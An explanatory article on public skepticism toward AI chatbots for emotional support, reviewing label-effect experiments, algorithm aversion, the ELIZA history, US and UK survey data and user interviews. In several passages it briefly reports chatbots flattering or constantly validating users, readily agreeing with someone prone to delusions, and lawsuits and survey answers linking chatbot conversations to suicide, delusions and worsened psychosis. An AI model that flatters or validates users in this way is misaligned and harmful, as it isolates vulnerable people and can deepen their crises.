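# Public skepticism toward AI chatbots for emotional support, and how prior beliefs shape users' reactions

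## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A support chatbot is a program that people talk to, by text or voice, about stress, low mood, loneliness or personal problems, whether or not its makers built it for that. Nearly a quarter of American adults have tried AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. But many people doubt that a machine is suited to such conversations.

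Suppose a woman writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her, and she gets the reply, "That sounds exhausting, especially when you are the one who keeps trying." A researcher shows the exchange to two readers, telling one that a volunteer wrote the reply and the other that a chatbot did. The first reader may take the reply as a sign that someone spent a few minutes on the woman's trouble and cared about it. The second may find the reply competent but believe that no thought or care went into it, or may simply dislike chatbots and look for faults.

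Two readers could react differently because of temperament, so researchers recruit hundreds and assign the labels at random. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies of this general kind with 6,282 participants. People rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them, according to the Hebrew University's summary of the paper (2025). These readers were biased if they were rating only the wording, which did not change, but not necessarily if they were rating a gesture from one person to another, because the sender is part of that gesture.

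### Four attitudes under one name

In discussions of support chatbots, "skepticism" can mean several things. Some people refuse to use one for anything personal. Some would use one but expect little from it. Some rate a reply lower because a machine produced it. Others think support chatbots harm people, which they can believe even if they think the replies are good.

A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others. Someone who expects little from a chatbot may still use one at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. Another person may think the replies are excellent but refuse to use the chatbot for fear of who stores the conversations. The worry about harm often depends on users liking the replies. For example, psychologists interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science fear that constant validation will draw users away from friends who disagree with them,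 which would make little sense if users found the validation worthless.

Experiments have found such splits too, as in a 2026 paper titled *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. People's expectations can also differ from their later ratings. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 employed American adults on support after small slights, such as a rude remark. Participants expected less empathy from AI than from people. After real conversations, they reported that the AI had exceeded their expectations by more than human supporters had, and this raised their opinion of how well the support worked. A survey of what people expect from a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what they will think of one after using it, although exceeding low expectations doesn't make AI better than a person.

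### What people mean by empathy

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "empathy," a word that psychologists themselves use loosely. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis, an emeritus professor of psychology at Eckerd College, told the Association for Psychological Science. Three components recur in these definitions, under various names.

Suppose a colleague has just missed a promotion. Cognitive empathy is understanding what the colleague feels, such as working out that the money matters less to them than hearing the news in front of the whole team. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, so that your own mood drops as you listen. Motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help, so that you give up your evening to sit with them. Davis and his coauthors call roughly the same things perspective taking, vicarious affect, and sympathy or compassion,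 and recommend that researchers say which one they mean.

The distinction matters here because readers can check only cognitive empathy in a written reply, by judging whether it reflects an accurate understanding of the situation. Emotional and motivational empathy are facts about the author that readers cannot confirm from the text. Most people do not believe software has these two kinds of empathy. Research on mind perception examines how far people ascribe a mind to something. Raveendhran and Foulk find a fairly consistent pattern in this research, with people seeing AI as much less able than humans to feel, whatever they think of its ability to reason and plan.

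Feeling heard is the recipient's sense that whoever replied has understood, validated and valued them. Because the feeling belongs to the recipient, it can arise without any kind of empathy in the author, and an author's empathy doesn't guarantee it.

### Algorithm aversion

Older research suggests a more general explanation, that people judge machines less favourably whatever the task. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its usual name. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to a machine's when the machine does as well or better. For example, people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula even though the formula is more accurate.

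In the first of five studies, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Others made 15 themselves, did both, or did neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus, which paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that was close enough. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. Yet people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform human forecasters.

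Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route trusts their own judgement again the next day, but stops trusting the satellite navigation if it picks the same route.

Doubts about support chatbots fit only loosely under algorithm aversion. A forecast has a right answer, so participants who rejected the model were wrong and lost money, but nobody can calculate what the reader of the message about the sister lost by preferring the volunteer. The aversion in these experiments also came from seeing a machine make mistakes, whereas many people who doubt support chatbots have never used one. People also don't avoid algorithms for every task. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews mixed evidence. People relied on friends over recommendation software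 for books, films and jokes, while research on logic problems suggested the opposite. If the task matters that much, comforting someone is probably closer to recommending jokes than to solving logic problems.

### Separating the author from the label

In daily life, people see a chatbot's name on the messages it writes. If they like those messages less than a friend's, the reason may be worse writing or the name itself. An experimenter can separate the two effects by mislabeling some of the messages. The table shows this design, with invented average ratings on a seven-point scale.

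| Real author | Readers hear that a human wrote it | Readers hear that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 (true) | 4.5 (false) |
| AI | 5.5 (false) | 5.0 (true) |

Within a row, the text stays the same and only the named author changes. The difference between the cells in either row is the label effect, here a loss of half a point when the experimenter names an AI. Within a column, the named author stays the same and the text changes, so the difference is the source effect, here a gain of half a point for the AI's writing. The two cells that name the true author are both 5.0 because these effects cancel. An investigator who ran only those two conditions would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that people do not care who comforts them.

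In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) independently varied whether a human or an AI wrote a message and which of the two participants were told had written it. Participants were therefore sometimes told the wrong author, as Labroots (2024) reported. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two kinds of message scored about the same, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

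Many experiments use only the bottom row: every participant reads AI-written text, and only the named author varies. This isolates the label effect cheaply, but doesn't show whether the chatbot writes better or worse than a person would. All such designs also assume that readers believe what the experimenter tells them, though they may believe it only partly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one experiment of this type, in which the more AI editing readers suspected in a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it.

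To compare experiments that use different rating scales, researchers often report Cohen's d. They take the difference between two group averages and divide it by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If the individual ratings in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the half-point label effect gives a d of 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* provides a real example. Readers told that a human wrote the medical advice rated it as more empathic than readers told that an AI wrote it, with a d of 0.27 and a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.42.

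If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that about 61% of readers in the human-label group gave a score above the AI-label group's average. If the label had no effect, 50% would. The two groups' ratings mostly overlap. The AI label also lowered ratings of reliability by almost the same amount (0.28) but did not change ratings of clarity, so in this case at least, the effect was not limited to empathy.

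### From ELIZA to general chatbots

The dispute is much older than these measurements. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which many people now regard as the first chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, and that its fame led people to overlook this purpose.

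Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program simply scanned a typed sentence for keywords, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's own statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. This assumption, which the patient supplies, preserves what Weizenbaum called the "sense of being heard and understood".

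Weizenbaum opened the paper by predicting that a program loses its magic once somebody explains how it works. ELIZA's users did not bear this out. Some were very hard to convince that it was not human, as he noted in the paper, but the more interesting cases are the users who knew it was a program. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that the programmer Avdi Grimm (2023) recorded himself reading, and concluded that brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* recounts that later writers named the habit of reading understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) describes a similar scene at Stanford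 in 1965, when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov began typing his private worries about his wife and children during a demonstration. These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum had a case to make with his, but they show that people can confide in a machine even when they know it is one.

The Stanford program belonged to Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work and later fell out with him. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) hoped for a tool that hospitals short of therapists could use. In the passage Weizenbaum quotes, they imagined one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour, with a human therapist still involved in its design and operation. McCorduck writes that patients in state hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, and Colby argued that a machine was better than that.

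Weizenbaum's objection applied even if the program worked. He held that to help someone with emotional troubles, the helper must share in the person's experience of them and come to understand them that way, which makes emotional empathy, as defined above, a condition of help. He also claimed more broadly that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied that computer psychotherapy "would be moral if it would cure people", as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. Colby compared the machine with having no helper at all, while Weizenbaum compared it with a human helper, and many current disagreements involve the same difference.

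Later programs put Colby's idea into practice on a modest scale. Woebot, a self-help app from Stanford psychologists and computer scientists, led users through exercises using dialogue that people had largely written in advance. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 brought a larger change. General-purpose chatbots like it run on large language models, which compose each reply instead of choosing it from a script. People began bringing them personal problems, although they were built for all sorts of tasks. The old complaint that chatbots only repeat users' words back to them no longer applies, but people can still object that nobody is there.

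### What different studies can show

Surveys can measure how common each kind of skepticism is, including among people who have never tried a support chatbot. But they cannot show how respondents would react to an actual reply, and someone who rejects an "AI therapist" may be rejecting the phrase rather than the chatbot itself. Interviews and app reviews record what people noticed in real conversations about their own lives, but the participants are self-selected. For example, people who lost interest after a day are less likely to write a review than people with strong feelings.

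Experiments that vary only the named author can establish that the label causes a difference in ratings, but they are usually artificial, with a short exchange that is often about somebody else's problem. Letting participants choose a source can test whether low ratings lead to avoidance. Having them hold a live conversation and compare it with what they expected can test whether low expectations persist after they use the chatbot. Other experiments change what people believe about a chatbot before the conversation starts, without changing the chatbot. Any resulting change in what users feel or report is an expectation effect, but even a large effect does not show whether the belief behind it was false.

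## What surveys show about public attitudes

Pollsters have mostly asked people whether they think support chatbots do harm and whether they would use one themselves. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults whether AI chatbots "do more to help or hurt people who use them" for support with loneliness, depression or stress. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report the answers in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*.

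| Problem | Hurt more than help | Help more than hurt | Unsure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 27% | 14% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% | 31% | 18% |

More people chose "hurt" than "help" on each question, but fewer than 40% chose "hurt" on any of them. Among those who chose one or the other, about two-thirds said "hurt" for loneliness and for depression, and 57% did for stress. People may think a few sensible suggestions can relieve stress, whereas a lonely person lacks company, which many would say a program cannot provide.

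The "not sure" groups are large partly because Pew Research Center offered "not sure" as an answer, as the question wording in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows. Many respondents also had little experience to draw on, since 49% never used a chatbot for anything. Six in ten Americans did not say that chatbots hurt lonely people, so the survey does not show that Americans in general hold that view.

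### Young adults use them most and criticise them most

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports use by age from Pew's earlier survey of 5,119 adults, in February 2026. The table shows these figures alongside the June answers about loneliness. The last column, calculated from Pew's rounded figures, shows the share who said "hurt" among those who said either "hurt" or "help".

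| Age | Use chatbots for emotional support | Say "hurt" | Say "help" | Not sure | "Hurt" among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

Among adults under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support and 23% think chatbots help lonely people. The users could therefore all be among those who think chatbots help, though some probably use them despite believing they are harmful.

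Adults under 30 also say "hurt" more often than people over 65, mainly because they are less often unsure. Among people who took a side, the oldest were more negative than the youngest, and the gap was wider for depression (80% against 64%) and stress (68% against 52%) than for loneliness. Young adults have heard more about chatbots. Two-thirds told Pew in February that they had heard a lot, compared with a fifth of those 65 and over.

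General pessimism about AI doesn't explain this pattern, because young adults are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on society but not about chatbots as emotional support. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative and 14% positive, compared with 35% and 15% of people 65 and over. Young adults are still more pessimistic when the undecided are left out.

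### Differences between ethnic groups

Asian adults were the only group in the June survey to lean clearly towards saying chatbots help. For loneliness, 37% of them said chatbots help more and 25% said they hurt more, compared with 16% and 43% of White adults. Asian adults also leaned towards "help" for stress (34% to 21%), but the difference for depression (30% to 26%) was too small to show a clear lean. Hispanic and Black adults fell between Asian and White adults. On stress, Black adults were about evenly divided between "help" and "hurt", with 36% unsure.

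Pew sampled extra Asian adults to get a more precise estimate, as Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) explain in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. But it interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its results for Asian Americans represent only those who speak English. They leave out immigrants who speak mostly Vietnamese or Korean and who might have particular trouble finding a therapist.

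Use of chatbots for emotional support roughly follows the same order as approval. In *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 17% of Asian adults, 15% of Black adults, 13% of Hispanic adults and 7% of White adults in the February survey used chatbots this way. They also found that Asian adults' greater optimism about AI persisted after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. Familiarity may partly explain this optimism, since 70% of Asian adults use chatbots for some purpose, compared with 46% of White adults, but optimism could just as well lead people to try chatbots.

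### Willingness to use one

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults to imagine that they were seeking mental health support, and 79% said they would not want to use an AI chatbot for it. Pew's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) also reports that 28% thought such chatbots should not be available to anyone, while another 46% would have restricted them to people who were also seeing a therapist. Even among respondents who had already heard of these chatbots, 71% did not want to use one.

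This is a useful but old baseline. Pew's report describes programs that offer mindfulness check-ins and "automated conversations", which sounds more like Woebot than a current chatbot. Later polls also use different questions, so differences in results between polls don't establish a trend.

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,502 US adults about AI tools for mental health. It found that 11% were open to using them and 49% were reluctant, while 8% trusted their recommendations and 53% did not. The most common concern was a lack of human understanding or emotional nuance (53%). Next were inaccurate or harmful advice (50%) and privacy (49%), concerns that would also apply to chatbots used for other purposes. A lack of empathy or emotional intelligence was chosen by 42%.

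In spring 2026, 66% of Americans told YouGov they would be uncomfortable working with an AI therapist instead of seeing a human therapist in person, while 23% said they would be comfortable. A majority (55%) thought AI was worse than professionals at conducting therapy, and 10% thought it was better. Half expected it to still be worse in ten years, which suggests that many respondents see the problem as more than a temporary lack of skill.

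YouGov also found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI making mental health problems worse rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% in spring 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 29% to 45%. But the share of adults under 30 who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37% in 2026. The 2026 figures for this age group come from subsamples of polls of about 1,100 people, so the exact size of either rise is uncertain. Concern and comfort can increase together. A student who has found a chatbot useful after a break-up may worry more about what it would tell a friend with delusions, because the student now knows how readily it agrees.

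Americans seem to want only humans to handle health tasks that could go badly wrong, and emotional support is one of several such tasks. In May 2026, Verasight, another polling company, gave 1,000 US adults a list of health tasks and asked for which they would trust only a human healthcare provider. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 54.8% chose emotional support, 62.9% chose adjusting medicines, 57.5% chose answering concerns about medicines, and 50.9% chose interpreting lab data or health records. With a margin of error of 3.3 points, emotional support is hard to tell apart from most of the others. Only dietary advice was much lower, at 31.8%.

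### Britain and other countries

The best comparison from outside the United States is probably the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK adults in late 2024, using a panel that recruits its members at random. They asked separately how beneficial and how concerning each of eight uses of AI seemed, so respondents could rate the same use as both.

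Only 36% of respondents saw mental health chatbots as beneficial, compared with 45% for driverless cars and 55% for robotic care assistants. And 63% were concerned about the chatbots; only driverless cars concerned more people. Yet 63% considered general-purpose large language models beneficial, although people use ChatGPT for the same conversations. Mental health chatbots evidently rated lower because of their stated purpose. However, only 25% had heard of them before the survey, so most respondents were judging them from a short description.

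A more recent British poll allows a closer comparison with Pew's. King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership of London hospitals and a university, worked with two other bodies to survey 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. More people thought AI chatbots were bad for mental health (42%) than good (31%). Opinion was more negative than positive in both countries, but by a smaller margin in Britain. Younger people again appear more skeptical, at least about AI in medicine generally. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, 49% opposed its use in clinical decisions in the National Health Service, compared with 36% of those 65 and over.

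Other countries may be more welcoming. In a Bournemouth University-led survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries, 61% of all respondents and 41% of those in the UK said they would be happy to use AI for counselling, according to Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026). The researchers suggested that long waits for mental health services might explain this willingness. Even the British figure is much higher than the 11% of Americans who told YouGov they were "open" to AI for mental health. The two countries are unlikely to differ that much, and the surveys asked quite different questions. Bournemouth University also reports that three-quarters of respondents would use an AI chat tool as a companion and friend, while only 14% of Americans told YouGov that they had talked to AI for companionship, which takes more commitment than saying they would.

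### How many people already use them

Estimates of use vary even more than opinions do. Two of the highest come from *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, in which the British charity Mental Health UK reports its own polling, and *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, for which Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025.

| Source | Country and date | What counted as use | Share |
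|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US, August 2025 | Ever used an AI tool for mental health or emotional well-being | 4% |
| YouGov | US, spring 2026 | Have used AI for therapy | 6% |
| YouGov | US, spring 2026 | Have used AI for advice on a personal matter | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Verasight | US, May 2026 | Mental health or emotional support in the past three months | 10% |
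| Ueda and colleagues | US, ages 18–49, October 2025 | Mental health concerns, at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | UK, late 2024 | Any experience of a mental health chatbot | 7% |
| King's Health Partners | UK, March 2026 | Therapy or wellbeing support instead of a trained professional | 10% |
| Mental Health UK | UK | Chatbots for mental health support | Over a third |

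In spring 2026, YouGov put two questions to the same population within days of each other and got 6% for "therapy" and 25% for "advice on a personal matter". A woman who had spent an evening telling ChatGPT that her sister had stopped speaking to her would probably say no to the first question and yes to the second. The 10% that Pew and Verasight both found is a reasonable estimate for emotional support in the ordinary sense, but the true figure depends on where one draws the line between support and advice.

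Ueda and colleagues' 35% is well above Pew's 20% for adults under 30, even though they counted only people who turned to AI at least weekly, while Pew counted anyone who had ever done so. Their broad definition of mental health concerns, which included personal difficulties as well as illness, may have raised the figure, but the more likely reason is who took part. The researchers recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members spend a lot of time on computers, and the invitation said the survey was about seeking help for mental health. About 70% of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers warn against treating the figure as a national estimate.

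Even in this group, AI was rarely the main source of help. When asked to name up to three sources they usually turned to, 60% of respondents chose family, 58% chose friends, and 19% chose general AI tools such as ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the weekly users turned to AI on only one or two days a week.

### Why heavy users rate AI and professionals alike

Ueda and colleagues' survey is more valuable for how it measured attitudes than for its count of users. The researchers asked half of the respondents to imagine having a mental health concern and the other half to imagine having suicidal thoughts. All respondents then rated human professionals and AI tools as sources of help, in random order. They rated each source on nine scales between opposites, such as "useless" and "useful" or "healthy" and "unhealthy". The researchers averaged the nine ratings into one score, with higher scores indicating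 a more favourable view.

AI scored about 1.7 points lower than professionals on this seven-point scale for a general concern and 2.0 points lower for suicidal thoughts. These differences (Cohen's d of 1.20 and 1.36) are more than four times the difference the label made to the perceived empathy of medical advice (0.27). The comparison is loose because the medical advice was the same text under two labels, while professionals and chatbots differ in training, accountability and much else. Still, it suggests that the label alone explains only a small part of the public's skepticism toward AI as a source of help.

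Heavy users departed from the pattern. The researchers put 99 people (5.5%) in this group because they used AI for mental health every day, or less often but for longer at a time. They describe these people as regularly spending hours on it, but the definition also includes someone who types for ten minutes a day. The 56 heavy users who imagined a general concern rated AI 5.6 on average and professionals 5.3. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real preference in either direction. Heavy users who imagined suicidal thoughts still rated professionals higher.

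Selection could produce this result because people who already thought well of chatbots had more reason to use them heavily, while those who tried one and found it useless stopped and never joined the group. Experience could also produce it if doubtful people changed their minds as the conversations helped. The second explanation fits Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that conversations with AI exceeded people's low expectations. A one-time survey cannot separate the two explanations. To do so, researchers would have to measure attitudes before first use and again months later, including among people who gave up.

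The survey is evidence against one selection explanation, that heavy users are people whom therapists have disappointed. AI users and non-users had about the same opinion of human professionals, and heavy users stood out only in their opinion of AI. Of the 99 heavy users, 83 had seen a professional. About half of those 83 said they saw professionals less often since they had begun using AI, compared with 24% of lighter users. These answers relied on memory, though, and people whose treatment had already ended were the most likely to report a drop, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

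People who had thought about suicide in the past year were also more likely to be heavy users, with odds 2.4 times those of other respondents after adjustment for other characteristics. The group with the most favourable view of AI support therefore includes a disproportionate number of people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

### How far to trust the answers

Polls of the whole public mostly record the views of people who are feeling all right and have to guess what they would want if they were seeking help. The 79% in Pew's 2022 survey who didn't want a chatbot were mostly making this guess about a kind of program they had never tried. Needing help seems to change what people do. Ueda and colleagues found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health, after the same kind of adjustment.

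Pew's June 2026 question asks people to guess about others rather than themselves. People report milder effects from their own use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February, 74% of American chatbot users told Pew that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, while 16% said they helped and 9% said they hurt. But most of these users were looking things up, and only a fifth used chatbots for emotional support, so the figures are weak evidence about lonely users.

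In a King's Health Partners survey, 53% of Britons who had used AI for health advice said it had been good for their own mental health, whereas only 31% of the public thought chatbots were good for mental health in general. This gap could mean that the public overestimates the harm, but users may also fail to notice harm to themselves, and people whom a chatbot has hurt badly are unlikely to fill in a survey. Users aged 18 to 24 were the least content, with 25% saying that AI health advice had been bad for their mental health. Among people who had used chatbots specifically for mental health support, Mental Health UK found that 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis and 11% said one had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis.

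Answers also depend heavily on what the question compares the chatbot with. When King's Health Partners asked whom people would trust to provide psychological therapy, 46% said they would trust a doctor much more than AI, and 1% said the reverse. When the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift but changed nothing about the AI, the 46% figure fell to 25%. Mentioning a six-month waiting list would presumably lower it further. Weizenbaum and Colby's old disagreement was also about what to compare a chatbot with.

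The results also depend on who answers. YouGov and King's Health Partners used online panels, and YouGov's consists of people who signed up for it. Pollsters weight the results so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other characteristics, but that doesn't correct for an unusual interest in technology. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses and interviews some members by phone, which makes its figures the most reliable of the American ones. Even so, its response rate in June was 86% among the panel members it contacted, but only 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later left it.

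The effect of news coverage is harder to account for. Kikuchi and colleagues note that they ran their survey at a time of high-profile cases, and link to an August 2025 New York Times article about ChatGPT and suicide. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2025 Associated Press report on seven lawsuits over claims that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions. In YouGov's polling, concern rose over the same months. The news could have contributed to that rise, but many more people had also tried chatbots by then, and Americans were worried about AI for many other reasons. Reporters cover deaths but rarely conversations that left someone feeling a little better, so people who know support chatbots only from the news have heard mostly about the worst outcomes. Their fear may still be justified, because a rare but fatal failure can outweigh many mildly helpful conversations.

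## What people say after using a support chatbot

Most people who answered those polls had never confided in a chatbot. People who have just talked to one can speak from experience, and some still object to the chatbot even after a conversation that seems to have helped. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, asked 100 employees of a large US technology company to work through a stressful work situation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

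The exercise used cognitive reappraisal, changing how you interpret an event to change how you feel about it. The chatbot asked eleven questions in a fixed order. The first six covered what had happened, what troubled the person most, what they thought and felt about it, and what they did or avoided as a result. Participants then summarised their answers as a chain from trigger to thought to feeling to behaviour. In the last four questions, the chatbot asked whether the trigger justified such strong feelings, whether they could treat it as a challenge instead of a threat, what other perspectives they could take, and how they might react next time. It acknowledged each answer and asked for missing details, but gave no advice and left the new interpretation to the user. One participant felt unsupported by colleagues at the start, and by the ninth question was wondering whether the job itself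 had burnt them out.

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the exercise. Their stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation of the initial ratings gives an effect size (d) of about 0.3, which is small but probably not due to chance. However, the study had no control group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the drop. Some people would have calmed down in that time anyway. Writing about a problem can also help, and one participant compared the session to keeping a journal. Others may have felt they should report an improvement because the exercise was meant to produce one.

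After the session, all participants had to write down what they had liked and disliked. They were not asked for opinions about AI, but several gave them. One was annoyed to be talking to a chatbot at all. Another disliked "the fact that it was not a real person", and a third did not trust software that cannot feel emotions. Two more objected to the chatbot's sympathetic remarks. One wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying," and the other thought the chatbot was trying too hard and not quite succeeding.

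Other participants also knew they were talking to a machine but didn't mind. One called a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and another felt the bot was trying to be understanding. Several were glad that nobody was judging them, including one who could vent "without fear of judgment".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, so we can't tell from these comments how common the objections are. The study's design could have raised or lowered the number of complaints. The question about dislikes was compulsory, so even satisfied users had to think of something. But participants knew beforehand that the study was about AI, and the researchers have no data from anyone who gave up partway, so the people who most dislike chatbots are probably missing. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the complaints, since 95 of the 100 participants had been using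 chatbots for at least six months.

### Did the objections come from prior beliefs?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace these objections to beliefs that participants already held about AI. The wording of some complaints supports this. "Not a real person," for example, would apply to any chatbot, however well it wrote. Participants also reacted in opposite ways to the same exercise, which suggests that the difference came partly from the participants themselves.

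But the researchers never measured anyone's beliefs before the session, and the conversation itself could have produced the objections. One participant said the exchange felt "not human" because it seemed to follow a script. Another complained about being asked questions they had already answered, and a third said the chatbot assumed that everyone in the dispute was reasonable when the other team plainly wasn't. Someone irritated by these problems might well blame them on talking to a machine, and then write that they dislike chatbots.

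The complaint about mimicked empathy is particularly hard to interpret. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to acknowledge the user's situation as it went through the questions, and a human interviewer who offered sympathy before each new question might also seem insincere. The model also wrote different replies for each person, so those who found it kind may have received better ones.

If the researchers had asked users about their attitudes to AI beforehand, they could have checked whether skeptics were more likely to object afterwards. That still would not show whether skepticism caused the objections, which is why other researchers assign labels or expectations at random. Comments written afterwards also miss skeptics who were pleasantly surprised, because people who expected no help and then felt better have no particular reason to mention their earlier doubts.

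### Why regular users accept a machine that cannot feel

In interviews, researchers can at least ask people how their opinions changed. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited 24 adults who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks the participants filled in a diary after these conversations, and then each gave an interview. The table shows how many of them raised some of the main themes.

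| Reasons for using a chatbot | Of 24 | Concerns and difficulties | Of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 24 | Misleading or inappropriate replies | 13 |
| Useful, personalised information | 24 | Stigma or conflict with other people | 13 |
| Feeling better during or after a conversation | 22 | Flattery, addiction or isolation | 12 |
| Safety from judgement and gossip | 17 | Companies' ethics | 8 |
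| | | Control over personal data | 6 |

The participants did not list the chatbot's lack of feelings among their concerns, although a lack of human understanding was the most common worry when YouGov polled the American public. Several did tell the interviewer that the chatbot had no feelings or life experience, and said that keeping this in mind helped them decide how far to trust it.

For some people, a chatbot's lack of feelings was a reason to use one. A participant called April (the names are pseudonyms) felt free to talk because a chatbot "can't form opinions about you". The employee who distrusted software without emotions started from much the same belief. If a machine has no experience, in the sense used in research on mind perception, it can neither sympathise with you nor despise you. Whether the lack of sympathy or the lack of contempt matters more may depend on the problem. Someone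 hiding a gambling debt from their family may mostly want to avoid contempt, whereas someone whose father has just died may want company in their grief.

Commenters on YouTube videos about companion chatbots gave similar reasons. *Can't help falling in love*, an analysis of their comments, quotes an isolated person who finds AI empathetic while realising that it is a machine, and who likes not having to worry about upsetting it. Another commenter wrote that, after trauma, it helps to know that the companion is not a human who could exploit you or leave. The comments are anonymous and nobody can check the histories behind them, but they suggest that some people are comparing the chatbot with people who have hurt them rather than with an attentive friend.

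Some of Volpato and colleagues' participants began as skeptics. One of them, Astrid, at first used ChatGPT only for factual questions, because "there is no point in sharing the emotional feelings with the robot". None of the skeptics had to believe that the chatbot had feelings before using it for personal matters. Nine of the 24 participants described moving gradually from ordinary tasks to personal ones, sometimes by accident. If this is typical, people who would reject an "AI therapist" in a poll could end up confiding in a chatbot they first used for everyday tasks.

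People can also become attached to a chatbot that they believe doesn't understand them. Syrl told the interviewer that the chatbot did not understand what they were saying "on a semantic or an emotional level". Syrl found this difficult to face, but also described coming to think of the chatbot as a friend, perhaps a best friend. Weizenbaum's secretary probably felt something similar, since she wanted privacy with ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. Xiam, by contrast, had the impression that certain versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, actually cared about people.

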